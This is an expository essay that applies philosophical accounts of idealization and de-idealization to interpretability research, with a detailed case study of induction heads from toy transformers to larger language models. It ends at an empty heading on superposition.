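# Galilean and multiple-models idealization in interpretability research

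## Three kinds of idealization and what it takes to remove one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The networks most people want explained are large language models, which are so big that researchers often start with a toy model instead. A toy model is a very small network, or an equation for one, that researchers build to show a single phenomenon under known conditions. It always contains assumptions that its builders know to be false of the large model. Philosophers of science call the deliberate use of such assumptions idealization, and they call the real system that a model represents its target. In interpretability, the target is a trained network or a class of them.

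Researchers who build a toy model on false assumptions may regard those assumptions as temporary and plan to remove them one by one until the model describes a real network. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, calls this Galilean idealization, a term he took from an earlier philosopher, Ernan McMullin. Researchers may instead plan to keep the assumptions because they think a system this complicated calls for several partial models that contradict one another and serve different purposes. Weisberg called this multiple-models idealization. He drew his cases from the established sciences, so applying his distinction to neural networks extends his scheme. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who draws a conclusion about a deployed system from a toy model needs to know whether somebody has checked the assumptions that separate the two, and whether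 anybody ever meant to.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors, so the vector at each position accumulates information. The transformer computes the next-token probabilities from the vector at the last position. A production model is a large language model that a company deploys to users.

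Inside the layers, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. For example, a head can carry a name from early in a paragraph to the place where it should come up again. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple non-linear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

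Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to improve its predictions, and the result is an enormous collection of unlabelled numbers. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the activations, with the activation vector extending further along that direction when the property is present. A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

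Given this anatomy, a researcher can simplify by leaving out the MLP layers, cutting the stack to one or two layers, replacing natural text with artificial data, or writing an equation for one layer instead of studying a whole network. All of these simplifications result in a false description of a production model.

### Weisberg's three kinds

When Weisberg wrote, philosophers recognized that idealization mattered, but after thirty years of literature they had no common account of what it was or what could justify it. He sorted idealizations by what modellers want from them. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg later argued in *Idealization* (2014) that there are three types, each with its own justification, rather than one unified concept.

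Galilean idealization means introducing a distortion, for the pragmatic reason that the true problem is too hard for now, and expecting that somebody will later remove it. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) reports Weisberg's view that the final goal is a completely accurate representation of all the target's properties, which better mathematics and faster computers should bring nearer. In computational chemistry, for example, quantum mechanics supplies an equation for the electrons in a molecule, but exact solutions exist only for the very simplest systems, so chemists compute approximate ones. As computers have improved, chemists have used cruder approximations less and treated bigger molecules. The name comes from Galileo, who wanted to know how bodies fall where nothing resists them. He had no such medium, so he used the least resistant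 one available and assumed that the difference was small. Experimenters can now produce a vacuum, so they no longer need the assumption.

Rohwer and Rice point out that a Galilean idealization loses its justification once progress overcomes the difficulty that motivated it. If the assumption stays in the model after that, it needs another defence.

Minimalist idealization aims to explain a phenomenon by keeping only the causal factors that make a difference to it, and the modeller does not intend to add the rest. For example, one account of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions make no difference to what the law predicts, and the modeller leaves them out to show this. The philosopher Michael Strevens divides an idealized model into a part that contains the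 factors that make a difference and a part whose false assumptions mark what is irrelevant. Another stock example is the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that point up or down and interact with their neighbours. Physicists use it to explain phase transitions in materials whose microscopic details are quite unlike it. In interpretability research, it would be a minimalist claim to say that a toy network contains everything relevant to a certain behaviour of large networks. This would be a bold claim, because it implies that the rest of the large network is irrelevant to that behaviour.

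Multiple-models idealization is the practice of building several related but incompatible models, with no expectation that one best model will replace them. Weisberg's example is the United States National Weather Service. Its forecasters use three models of the atmosphere, each with its own false assumptions, and the three are inconsistent with one another. The service keeps them all because it has found that together they give the most accurate predictions. As Rohwer and Rice note, the forecasters seem to give up accurate representation in order to get accurate prediction. (Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important present-day way of using many models.)

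Weisberg's case for using several models draws on Richard Levins, a population biologist who argued in 1966 that a modeller cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. Generality is how many systems the model covers, realism is how closely its structure follows the causes at work, and precision is how sharp its outputs are. The conflict between generality and precision is the easiest to see. Suppose an ecologist writes an equation for a population that grows at a rate *r*. If she leaves *r* open, the equation covers many species but predicts no definite number for any of them. If she sets *r* to 0.3 a year, it yields definite numbers but covers only populations that grow at that rate. If she adds the age structure and diseases of one particular herd, she gains realism but loses more generality. Different modellers can reasonably make different sacrifices, and then their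 models will disagree. The strictness of the trade-off is disputed, but the fact that these goals often conflict is reason enough to keep more than one model.

Weisberg calls the goal that determines what a modeller should include, and how accurately, a representational ideal. Under the ideal of completeness, the model should eventually include everything about the target, and each omission counts against it. A modeller who wants only the core causes leaves some things out on purpose. If the ideal is maximal predictive accuracy, the model's inner workings matter only through their effect on its output, so an opaque formula that forecasts well is better than a transparent one that forecasts badly. The ideal of generality favours a model that covers many actual or possible systems, even if it fits none of them closely. A research community can hold several of these ideals at once, and where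 they conflict, it tends to end up with several models.

The same model can involve any of the three kinds of idealization, depending on why a researcher uses it. Anna, Ben and Carla might all study the same small transformer without MLP layers, and so make the same false assumption. Anna's idealization is Galilean, because she leaves out the MLP layers only while the full network is too hard to study and plans to put them back. Ben's is minimalist, because he thinks attention alone accounts for the behaviour he cares about. Carla's is of the multiple-models kind, because she also keeps two other toy models that contradict this one and uses whichever suits her question.

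Classifying a toy model therefore requires evidence of both what researchers say they are aiming for and what they do afterwards. Neither is perfect evidence. Plans are easy to announce, and an assumption may remain after several years either because its users are content with it or because they tried to remove it and failed. Cases where researchers gained the means to drop an assumption are more informative. The Galilean reading gains support if they went back and dropped it, and loses some if they built another partial model alongside the old one instead.

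Some toy models may also fit none of the three kinds. Rohwer and Rice argue for a fourth kind, using the Hawk-Dove game from evolutionary biology as their example. The game shows how restraint in animal combat could evolve, but it is not meant to represent any actual population.

### Adding the complications back

De-idealization means removing a model's false assumptions or checking them against something more realistic. Discussions of it usually start with McMullin's 1985 article *Galilean Idealization*, in which he asked whether idealization must conflict with truth. According to Wayne's summary of the position in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Galilean idealizations come with techniques for restoring real-world detail, and theory must justify the corrections, so adjusting the model by hand until it matches the data does not count.

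McMullin distinguished construct idealization from causal idealization, in passages that *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) quotes. In construct idealization, the scientist simplifies the description and leaves some of the real thing's complexity out of the model. In causal idealization, the scientist simplifies the situation itself by setting up an artificial context in which a question about how two variables relate has a clear answer. Galileo's experiments are examples of causal idealization. According to McMullin, Galileo's insight was that one can understand a complex causal situation only by studying the lines of causation separately and combining them later.

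Construct idealization can be formal or material. In formal idealization, the scientist simplifies or omits relevant features, and later researchers correct the formula. In material idealization, the scientist leaves something unspecified, as Ernest Rutherford did with much of the structure of the atom, and later researchers have to discover the missing details. McMullin thought that both could sustain a research programme for years, and he took a model's fertility as evidence that it had got something right about its target's structure. Bakshi finds this argument less convincing in the formal case, calling it "a cheap way out".

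Both of McMullin's main forms of idealization occur in interpretability. An equation for one layer of a network is a construct idealization. A small network that researchers train on artificial data is closer to a causal idealization, because it is a real object in a simplified situation and they can experiment on it. Researchers can remove a construct idealization by rewriting the description, but to remove a causal one they have to show that mechanisms studied in isolation still work the same way in combination, which is not guaranteed in a large network.

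It helps to see a case in which the whole procedure works. Bakshi takes one from the philosopher John Norton. A body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium with a small friction coefficient μ. With *g* for the acceleration due to gravity, its speed *v* obeys

dv/dt = g − μv,

and the solution is

v(t) = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − gμt²/2 + gμ²t³/6 − …

In a vacuum μ is zero and the speed is gt, so the leading error of the vacuum model is gμt²/2, a fraction μt/2 of the predicted speed. The model's speed is about 5 per cent too high when μt is 0.1 and nearly 60 per cent too high when μt is 1. The error keeps growing after that, because the real body approaches a constant speed while the body in the model keeps accelerating. Someone using the simple formula can therefore calculate how wrong it is and decide when to stop using it.

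The philosopher of physics Lawrence Sklar calls such an idealization controllable. By his criterion, quoted in Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019), scientists can tell from theory how, and how much, conclusions about the idealized model will differ from what they find in the real system. Sometimes scientists do not know how to compensate for an idealization, and Sklar then calls it uncontrollable. Controllability is a demanding standard for toy networks because there is no accepted theory of language models comparable to the mechanics of falling bodies. Researchers who want to know how leaving out the MLP layers affects their conclusions therefore generally have to run an experiment.

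Norton uses the same example to separate approximation from idealization. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealization, in his sense, is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. Dropping the small terms from the equation gives an approximation to the speed of the real body. The body in a vacuum is an idealization because it is a different body. A small trained network is likewise a different network from the one people want to understand, so some of its properties may have no counterpart in the target.

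Wayne argues that even Galileo's pendulum, one of McMullin's model cases, is not fully correctable in McMullin's sense. Galileo treated the pendulum as free of air resistance. If resistance grows in proportion to speed, as he supposed, physicists can solve the corrected equation exactly and calculate how the swings shrink and the period lengthens. But for a real pendulum of the sort Galileo used, the resistance also has a component that grows with the square of the speed. The ordinary method of successive corrections then fails over long times, because it produces terms that grow without limit. Another technique gives answers of any desired accuracy, but it assumes that the amplitude and phase of the swing change slowly. Wayne objects that this assumption comes from watching pendulums and not from the equation. His standard is severe, since the technique yields a definite and measurable effect,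 slightly smaller than the one from linear resistance, and many physicists would be satisfied that they now know how much the simplification changed the result.

McMullin's other main example comes from atomic physics. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom as an electron that orbits an immobile nucleus, obeys Newtonian mechanics and gives off no radiation while in orbit. Physicists knew at the time that these assumptions were not strictly accurate, but the model predicted the Rydberg constant correctly to three figures. This constant fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) describes how Arnold Sommerfeld then replaced Newtonian motion with relativistic motion. His version refined Bohr's energy levels, predicted the fine structure of the spectrum, and reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly compared with light.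 This showed that Bohr's main results did not depend on the assumption Sommerfeld had removed. Many other assumptions remained. For example, the model still treated the proton as having no internal structure, and physicists had no theory of that structure until much later.

### Why removal is seldom reversal

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan describe four processes of de-idealization. They think it is mostly wrong to see de-idealization as the reverse of idealization, in which the modeller puts back the details she took away. Their evidence comes from economics, where policy makers and citizens expect models to apply to the world and economists constantly adapt them.

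Recomposing changes which causes the model contains. Knuuttila and Morgan draw on Marcel Boumans's observation that "all else being equal" covers three separate conditions. The modeller assumes some factors are absent, treats others as too small to matter, and holds others constant. Constant factors can be easy to vary, for example by replacing an average with a probability distribution. Absent factors are harder to add, since there may be many of them, they may depend on each other, and adding one can change how the existing parts behave. Factors treated as too small to matter can add up. Putting MLP layers back into an attention-only transformer is recomposing, and after training with those layers present, the attention heads may no longer do what they did without them.

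A modeller may also have to reformulate the model, changing its mathematical form. Economists have a standard model of saving in which two generations overlap, one working and one retired. Adding a third generation, of children, would make it somewhat more realistic but harder to manage. Some assumptions in a model like this serve only to make the derivation possible. If one is removed, the model may stop working, and it can be unclear what statement about the real world would replace it.

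Concretizing gives an abstract concept definite content. "Utility" in economics stands for whatever value a person gets from a good. Health economists have made it concrete as the quality-adjusted life-year, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is a year in full health. The scale is usable but still idealized, because it assumes that every step along it is equivalent, which looks doubtful near the ends. Knuuttila and Morgan also discuss the economist Frank Knight, who gave his rational economic man perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight came to think that this man had no intelligence at all and amounted to a slot machine, so making him realistic would have meant adding the power to reason, not just taking away some of his knowledge. In interpretability, "feature" is a similarly abstract concept. A theory can refer to features in the abstract, but anyone looking for them in a production model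 has to decide what counts as one, and different decisions are possible.

Finally, situating fits a model to a particular case. By the end of the nineteenth century, economists had versions of the supply-and-demand diagram for racehorses, where buyers and sellers are few, and for fish, which spoil. To apply the diagram to labour, they had to add a new concept, voluntary unemployment. Aid programmes that rest on an idealized model of behaviour may succeed in one place and disappoint in another. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that there is no reason to expect one de-idealization to work everywhere. The equivalent for language models would be a result from one production model that researchers must establish again in the next.

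Two arguments against reversal underlie the four processes. One is that reversal requires a model to be separable into assumptions, so that the modeller can correct one and leave the rest alone, but mathematical choices often bind the parts together. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, makes the same argument against philosophers who divide a model into accurate parts that account for its success and inaccurate parts that are harmless.

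The other argument is historical. Scientists tend to start with something simple, perhaps a template from another field, and rarely start from a full description of the world and strip it down. A model that started simple has no earlier, richer version to go back to. Knuuttila and Morgan remark of the reversal picture as a whole that "Deidealization as a reversal is clearly an idealization of its own."

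The historical argument applies better to some toy networks than to others. An attention-only transformer is a standard architecture with a known part missing, and a researcher can put that part back. An equation written from scratch to capture one suspected phenomenon has no known missing part. Before removing the idealization, the researcher must work out what the equation's terms correspond to in a real network, which Knuuttila and Morgan call concretizing and situating. The article *how narratives can deidealize models* starts from their analysis and suggests that scientists can de-idealize a model without replacing it with another mathematical model.

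### Checking without a complete description

Yichen Luo and Eugene Chua accept much of this but deny that scientists may therefore leave their idealizations unchecked, as some critics conclude. They agree that nobody can turn a model back into a full representation of its target, as Weisberg's version of the Galilean ideal demands, because physics has no such representation. By that standard, no one would have been justified in using Bohr's atom in the 1920s, or would be today. Scientists need to show only that the idealized model is close enough, in the respects that matter for their purpose, to something more realistic, which may contain idealizations of its own. A stick figure is close enough to a person for a rough study of how the arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for a study of facial expressions.

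Their strictest procedure is intra-model de-idealization, which stays inside one family of models and varies a parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume, amount of gas and temperature on the assumption that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds *a* for the attraction between molecules and *b* for their volume. As *a* and *b* go to zero, the ideal gas law returns. The comparison shows that the simple law set two parameters to zero without mentioning them, and that it is safe at low pressure and high temperature. The larger equation still treats molecules as hard, featureless spheres, so this is a partial removal. It is also not always possible. Some assumptions are so entangled that no single parameter corresponds to any of them, and sometimes the limit does not behave. Flat spacetime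 looks like the case in which the cosmological constant is zero, for instance, yet as the constant shrinks towards zero certain energies jump where one would expect them to approach their flat-spacetime values.

Inter-model de-idealization applies when no parameter links the simple model to a better one. The modeller checks whether the feature of interest also appears in a more realistic family of models built by other means. Luo and Chua's example is the black hole. The earliest models were exact solutions of Einstein's equations that assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that the singularity inside, where curvature becomes infinite, was an artefact of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise without the symmetry. To do so, they had to redefine a singularity as a place where the path of a particle or light ray cannot continue,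 so their concept was a recognizable successor of the old one rather than the same concept. Their proofs relied on a new assumption, that "trapped surfaces" exist, and mathematicians later showed that such surfaces form under generic starting conditions.

Luo and Chua extend this to comparisons between fields. In their example, confidence that gravitational waves carry energy rests partly on a formal and physical similarity to electromagnetic waves. This is a looser kind of support, and they concede that the physical similarity is open to debate.

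Measurement de-idealization compares a model with data rather than with another model. A single successful prediction counts for little. Luo and Chua look for a history of repeated refinements that shrink the gap between prediction and measurement, and they examine the pattern in the remaining gap. Newton's first calculation of how fast the moon's orbit turns gave only about half the observed rate, which shook people's faith in his theory of gravity. Alexis Clairaut later removed the discrepancy by carrying the calculation one order further. By contrast, refinements to Bohr's model of the atom helped for a time, but some discrepancies remained despite all of them, and physicists had turned away from the Bohr–Sommerfeld model even before Erwin Schrödinger's theory appeared.

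The Ising model shows how modest the early evidence can be. For decades most physicists thought it irrelevant to real magnets. In the 1960s, new measurements near the critical point of fluids let physicists test it against older theories on a quantity called δ, which describes how pressure varies with volume there. The older theories gave 3, the Ising model gave 5.20 ± 0.15, and the experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was off by 1.0 and its competitors by 1.2, so this result alone was weak evidence for it. Luo and Chua count in its favour that the agreement improved as theorists refined the model and experimenters refined their measurements, and that it extended to other quantities.

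McMullin would have had doubts about calling this de-idealization, since he distrusted corrections without a theoretical justification, however well the results fitted. Luo and Chua reply that sustained agreement across many settings is hard to get by accident. They cite quantum electrodynamics, whose calculating methods physicists used with great success for more than two decades before anyone could explain why they worked. They also accept that a stricter reader may reserve the term for comparisons between models of the same target and treat the rest as other ways of justifying an idealization.

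The looser procedures are worth considering for neural networks, as long as they are labelled accurately. Measurement is unusually easy there, because a researcher who has a network's weights can read every activation and alter any part to see what changes. Researchers can therefore test a toy model's predictions in a large network long before anyone can derive one from the other. But if a prediction holds in the large network, that shows only that the parts missing from the toy model did not spoil this prediction, and what those parts do is still unknown.

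Neural networks also complicate the premise that Luo and Chua share with their opponents. Physicists have no complete representation of an atom, but the developers of a language model have a complete list of its weights and can compute its output for any text. They lack a description that a person can follow. The main difficulty in removing a toy model's assumptions is therefore to restore what the model left out and still have an explanation, rather than to discover hidden facts.

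These accounts suggest three questions to ask of any toy model: which assumption researchers removed and by which process, what survived the removal, and where the work has stalled. Work can stall because every published model still makes some assumption, or because removing the assumption undoes the result. Bohr's model of the atom illustrates all three questions. Sommerfeld removed the assumption of Newtonian motion by recomposing the model within a family that has Bohr's version as its slow-moving limit. The energy levels survived with small corrections. The work stalled on discrepancies that no refinement could remove, and physicists replaced the model, though they still use it as a first approximation for hydrogen.

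## From attention-only transformers to induction heads in large models

The interpretability work that most resembles Sommerfeld's revision of Bohr's atom began at the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse-engineer small transformers, that is, to work out from the weights what procedure a network carries out. They started with the simplest networks they could build and made them more complicated, stopping at two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, a large model of the time.

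The toy transformers lacked biases, layer normalization and MLP layers. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its results. Leaving them out does not limit what the model can compute, because an extra dimension that always equals one can do the same job. Layer normalization rescales each vector before it enters a layer, and researchers can absorb it into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that varies with the input. So omitting biases is controllable in Sklar's sense, and omitting layer normalization is nearly so.

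Leaving out the MLP layers is a much bigger step, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. They did so partly to study attention heads in isolation, and partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers. In a plain statement of Galilean idealization, they called the gap "a major weakness of our work that we plan to focus on addressing".

### Zero, one and two layers

A transformer with no layers uses a matrix W_E to turn the current token into a vector and a matrix W_U to turn that vector into a score for every possible next token. The whole network is the product W_U W_E. It has no access to earlier tokens, so at best it can store which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

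Adding one layer of attention brings in the earlier tokens. Write *x*ᵢ for the vector at the current position and *x*ⱼ for the vector at position *j*, which may be the current position or an earlier one. A head first computes a score for each position,

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ,

and converts the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. It then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to the vector at the current position. The matrix W_QK (for "query" and "key") determines where the head takes information from, and W_OV (for "output" and "value") determines what it copies from there and how that affects the output. Researchers can study the two matrices separately.

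Because each layer adds its result to its input, Elhage and colleagues could expand the one-layer network into a sum. One term is the W_U W_E of the zero-layer network, and each head contributes one more. They could express each head as two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared this kind of understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but nobody can hold all the contents in mind.

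The large entries in these tables give rules of the form "A … B, so C", which Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams. If A occurred earlier and the current token is B, the rule makes C more likely. Most of the rules copy earlier tokens, and in one network 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens they attended to. The tables also explain some odd errors. A head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" has to store the links from "keep" to "in" and "at" in one table and those from "keep" to "mind" and "bay" in the other, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

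With a second layer, heads can use the information that first-layer heads have added to each vector. In small networks they mostly do this as induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the text so far is *kite moss lamp kite*. In the first layer, one head always attends to the previous position and adds a record of that token to the current vector, so the vector at *moss* contains a record of *kite*. In the second layer, the induction head's W_QK gives a high score to any position whose record matches the current token. The current token is *kite*, so nearly all the weight goes to *moss*. W_OV then copies *moss*, which makes it the likely continuation. The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], for any A and B. A one-layer network cannot follow it, because the vector at *moss* would contain no record of *kite*.

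Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked that the weight matrices had the mathematical properties expected of copying and matching. Later they found a bug in their code that had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the mechanism is slightly more complex than they first thought, but the link to the previous-token head remained.

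Other researchers have since found the same difference between one-layer and two-layer transformers. *Attention with Markov* used artificial data in which each token depends only on the one before. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism, but single-layer ones could not, and often learned only to predict tokens from their overall frequencies.

The second layer also made a new kind of head possible, so extending the one-layer analysis to more heads would not have described the two-layer network. Knuuttila and Morgan warn that restoring a part can change how the existing parts behave, and their warning therefore applies even to a network this small.

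### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues wrote that researchers can understand a one-layer attention-only transformer as a bigram model (a table of which token follows which) together with several skip-trigram models. A critic showed that researchers cannot always rewrite such a network as a list of skip-trigrams read off the weights, which is how some readers had interpreted the claim. The critic's counterexample is a task with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, in which the network is given the first three letters and has to predict the fourth.

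A skip-trigram looks at one earlier letter and adds a fixed amount to the score for T over F. Call these amounts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and let any fixed preference that comes from Q count towards *a* and *b*. The four strings then require

a + c > 0, b + d > 0, a + d < 0, b + c < 0.

The first two conditions make a + b + c + d positive and the last two make it negative, so no list of skip-trigrams works, but a single layer with two heads does. One head puts almost all its weight on B if B is present, and then adds nothing to either answer. If the string starts with A, this head attends to C or D instead, adding to T for C and to F for D. The other head puts almost no weight on C and D when A is present, and otherwise adds to F for C and to T for D. This is possible because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so attending to B takes weight away from C and D.

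One of the framework's authors replied that skip-trigrams compete for attention, much as proteins compete to bind, and that the paper had not meant to call them independent. The author also admitted not having realized that this competition could produce the behaviour. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the original paper mentions the competition in a footnote. But it shows that a toy network can need an idealized description of its own. The equation for the one-layer network is exact, apart from the omissions already mentioned, but the list of rules that people remember from it is a further simplification.

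The critic also argued that nobody can tell which rules a network uses without looking at the data it runs on. That led to an exchange about whether to study a toy network or a real one on a narrow kind of text. The framework's author was wary of narrow text, having once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Interesting patterns appeared at once, but the interpretation failed on the full range of text because the components also did other things, often most of the time. This author might prefer a toy network trained on the narrow task, because it would be clearer what was true of that network and that its features and circuits might not match those of a large one.

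Another researcher mostly agreed, and doubted that a well-known study of how GPT-2 picks the name that completes a sentence had taught more than studying a network trained only on that task would have. But anyone who wants to know why a particular model behaves strangely on one kind of input must study that model on that input. Critics also said the account of induction heads has the same weakness, since it describes what the heads do on repeated text, and how much else they do on other text is unknown. The framework's author thought most of these heads were mainly induction heads, based on an informal look at many examples.

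Both options are causal idealizations in McMullin's sense. The toy network makes the mechanism easier to establish but leaves open whether large networks contain it. For induction heads, researchers could check by looking for them in large networks.

### The same heads in networks of up to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th.

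Olsson and colleagues had to change what they meant by an induction head. Reading the mechanism off the weights was much harder in large models with MLP layers, so they used a behavioural test on a repeated random sequence. A head passes if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's probability. Like Penrose and Hawking with singularities, they redefined the concept to cover more cases. As a result, a head can pass the test using a different mechanism from the one found in attention-only models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

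"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers, including small attention-only networks with one to six layers, networks of the same depths with MLP layers restored, and full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap between the loss at the 50th token of the context and the loss at the 500th rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window.

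Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. In some networks they replaced each position's key, the vector that a head matches against, with a mixture of its own key and the previous one:

kⱼ → σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. This gives a single layer the one-place shift that normally takes two. If induction heads are behind the jump, one-layer networks should now show it, and they did. Two-layer networks showed it earlier than before.

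The strongest evidence came from ablation, removing a head from a trained network and measuring what changes. In small attention-only networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small networks with MLP layers, removing the induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but this result is harder to interpret because some in-context learning may come from attention and MLP layers working together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models.

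For those models, Olsson and colleagues relied on timing, examples and the similarity of the curves. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passes the random-sequence test also attends to the matching words when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines that fit the same abstract pattern as the current one. These heads may be matching similar meanings instead of identical tokens, but the researchers could not trace how.

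*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only networks, medium and causal in small networks with MLP layers, and medium and correlational in large ones. It also notes that heads in large models could work together in many other ways. If these mechanisms form at the same time as induction heads, they could account for more of the improvement in in-context learning than induction heads do. A 2024 survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, still called for further ablation studies and noted that the theory leaves out MLP layers.

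### Which heads matter in larger models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) ran such ablations on 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find the function-vector heads, the researchers took prompts that demonstrate a task, for example by listing words with their opposites, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. They then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts. If the right answer became more likely, that head was carrying information about the task.

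In most of the models, induction heads and function-vector heads overlapped little. Seven models had no overlap between the top 2 per cent of each kind, and the others had 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

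Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the attention heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks after ten worked examples. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. When they repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, from about zero in the 70-million-parameter model.

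This weakens the 2022 hypothesis considerably if in-context learning means learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues instead measured it as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from using "in-context learning" for both quantities.

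The type of task matters too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they had to learn to predict from the input. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. These results show that models of this size can depend on induction heads to continue a sequence. They do not settle the question Yin and Steinhardt raised, because the control does not separate out heads that do both jobs.

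Induction heads may also matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, which have published training snapshots, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. They also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once, which would lower their induction scores. To test the first explanation, they propose removing induction heads during training.

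### MLP layers in the network but not in the explanation

The claim that has held up best is that induction heads exist well beyond toy networks. They formed in every multi-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained, and Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores across model sizes. But the largest of these networks is small compared with the frontier models, some with trillions of parameters, that Olsson and colleagues named as their eventual target.

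Researchers restored depth, size and the natural variety of heads. They also restored MLP layers, in the sense that the later experiments ran on networks that had them, but they did not extend the weight-based explanation to those networks. Olsson and colleagues said they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. In Luo and Chua's terms, they had measurements and a comparison between two families of models, but no parameter that leads from one to the other.

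The obstacle is partly mathematical. Once the attention weights are known, an attention-only network only adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, so it can be split into separate paths. Neurons prevent this split. For example, if a neuron replaces negative values with zero, and one head contributes 3 to its input while another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Passing the two contributions through the neuron separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so the neuron's output can't be found by analysing each head alone and adding the results.

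Elhage and colleagues concluded that they would need to work out what individual neurons represent. They had little success, except with some neurons near the start of the network that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the attention-only method can explain less than the remaining third. In a 2023 update, they still called this the paper's biggest weakness.

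Meanwhile, other researchers went back to simplified networks to study how induction heads form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a longer context slows their emergence, and cites six earlier theoretical studies that use different architectures and assumptions about the data. This looks more like multiple-models idealization, since researchers keep using simple networks for a question that is hard to study in large ones. The Galilean plan to add the MLP layers to the explanation still depended on interpreting their neurons, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition made this so difficult.

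## The 2022 toy model of superposition and the assumptions behind it

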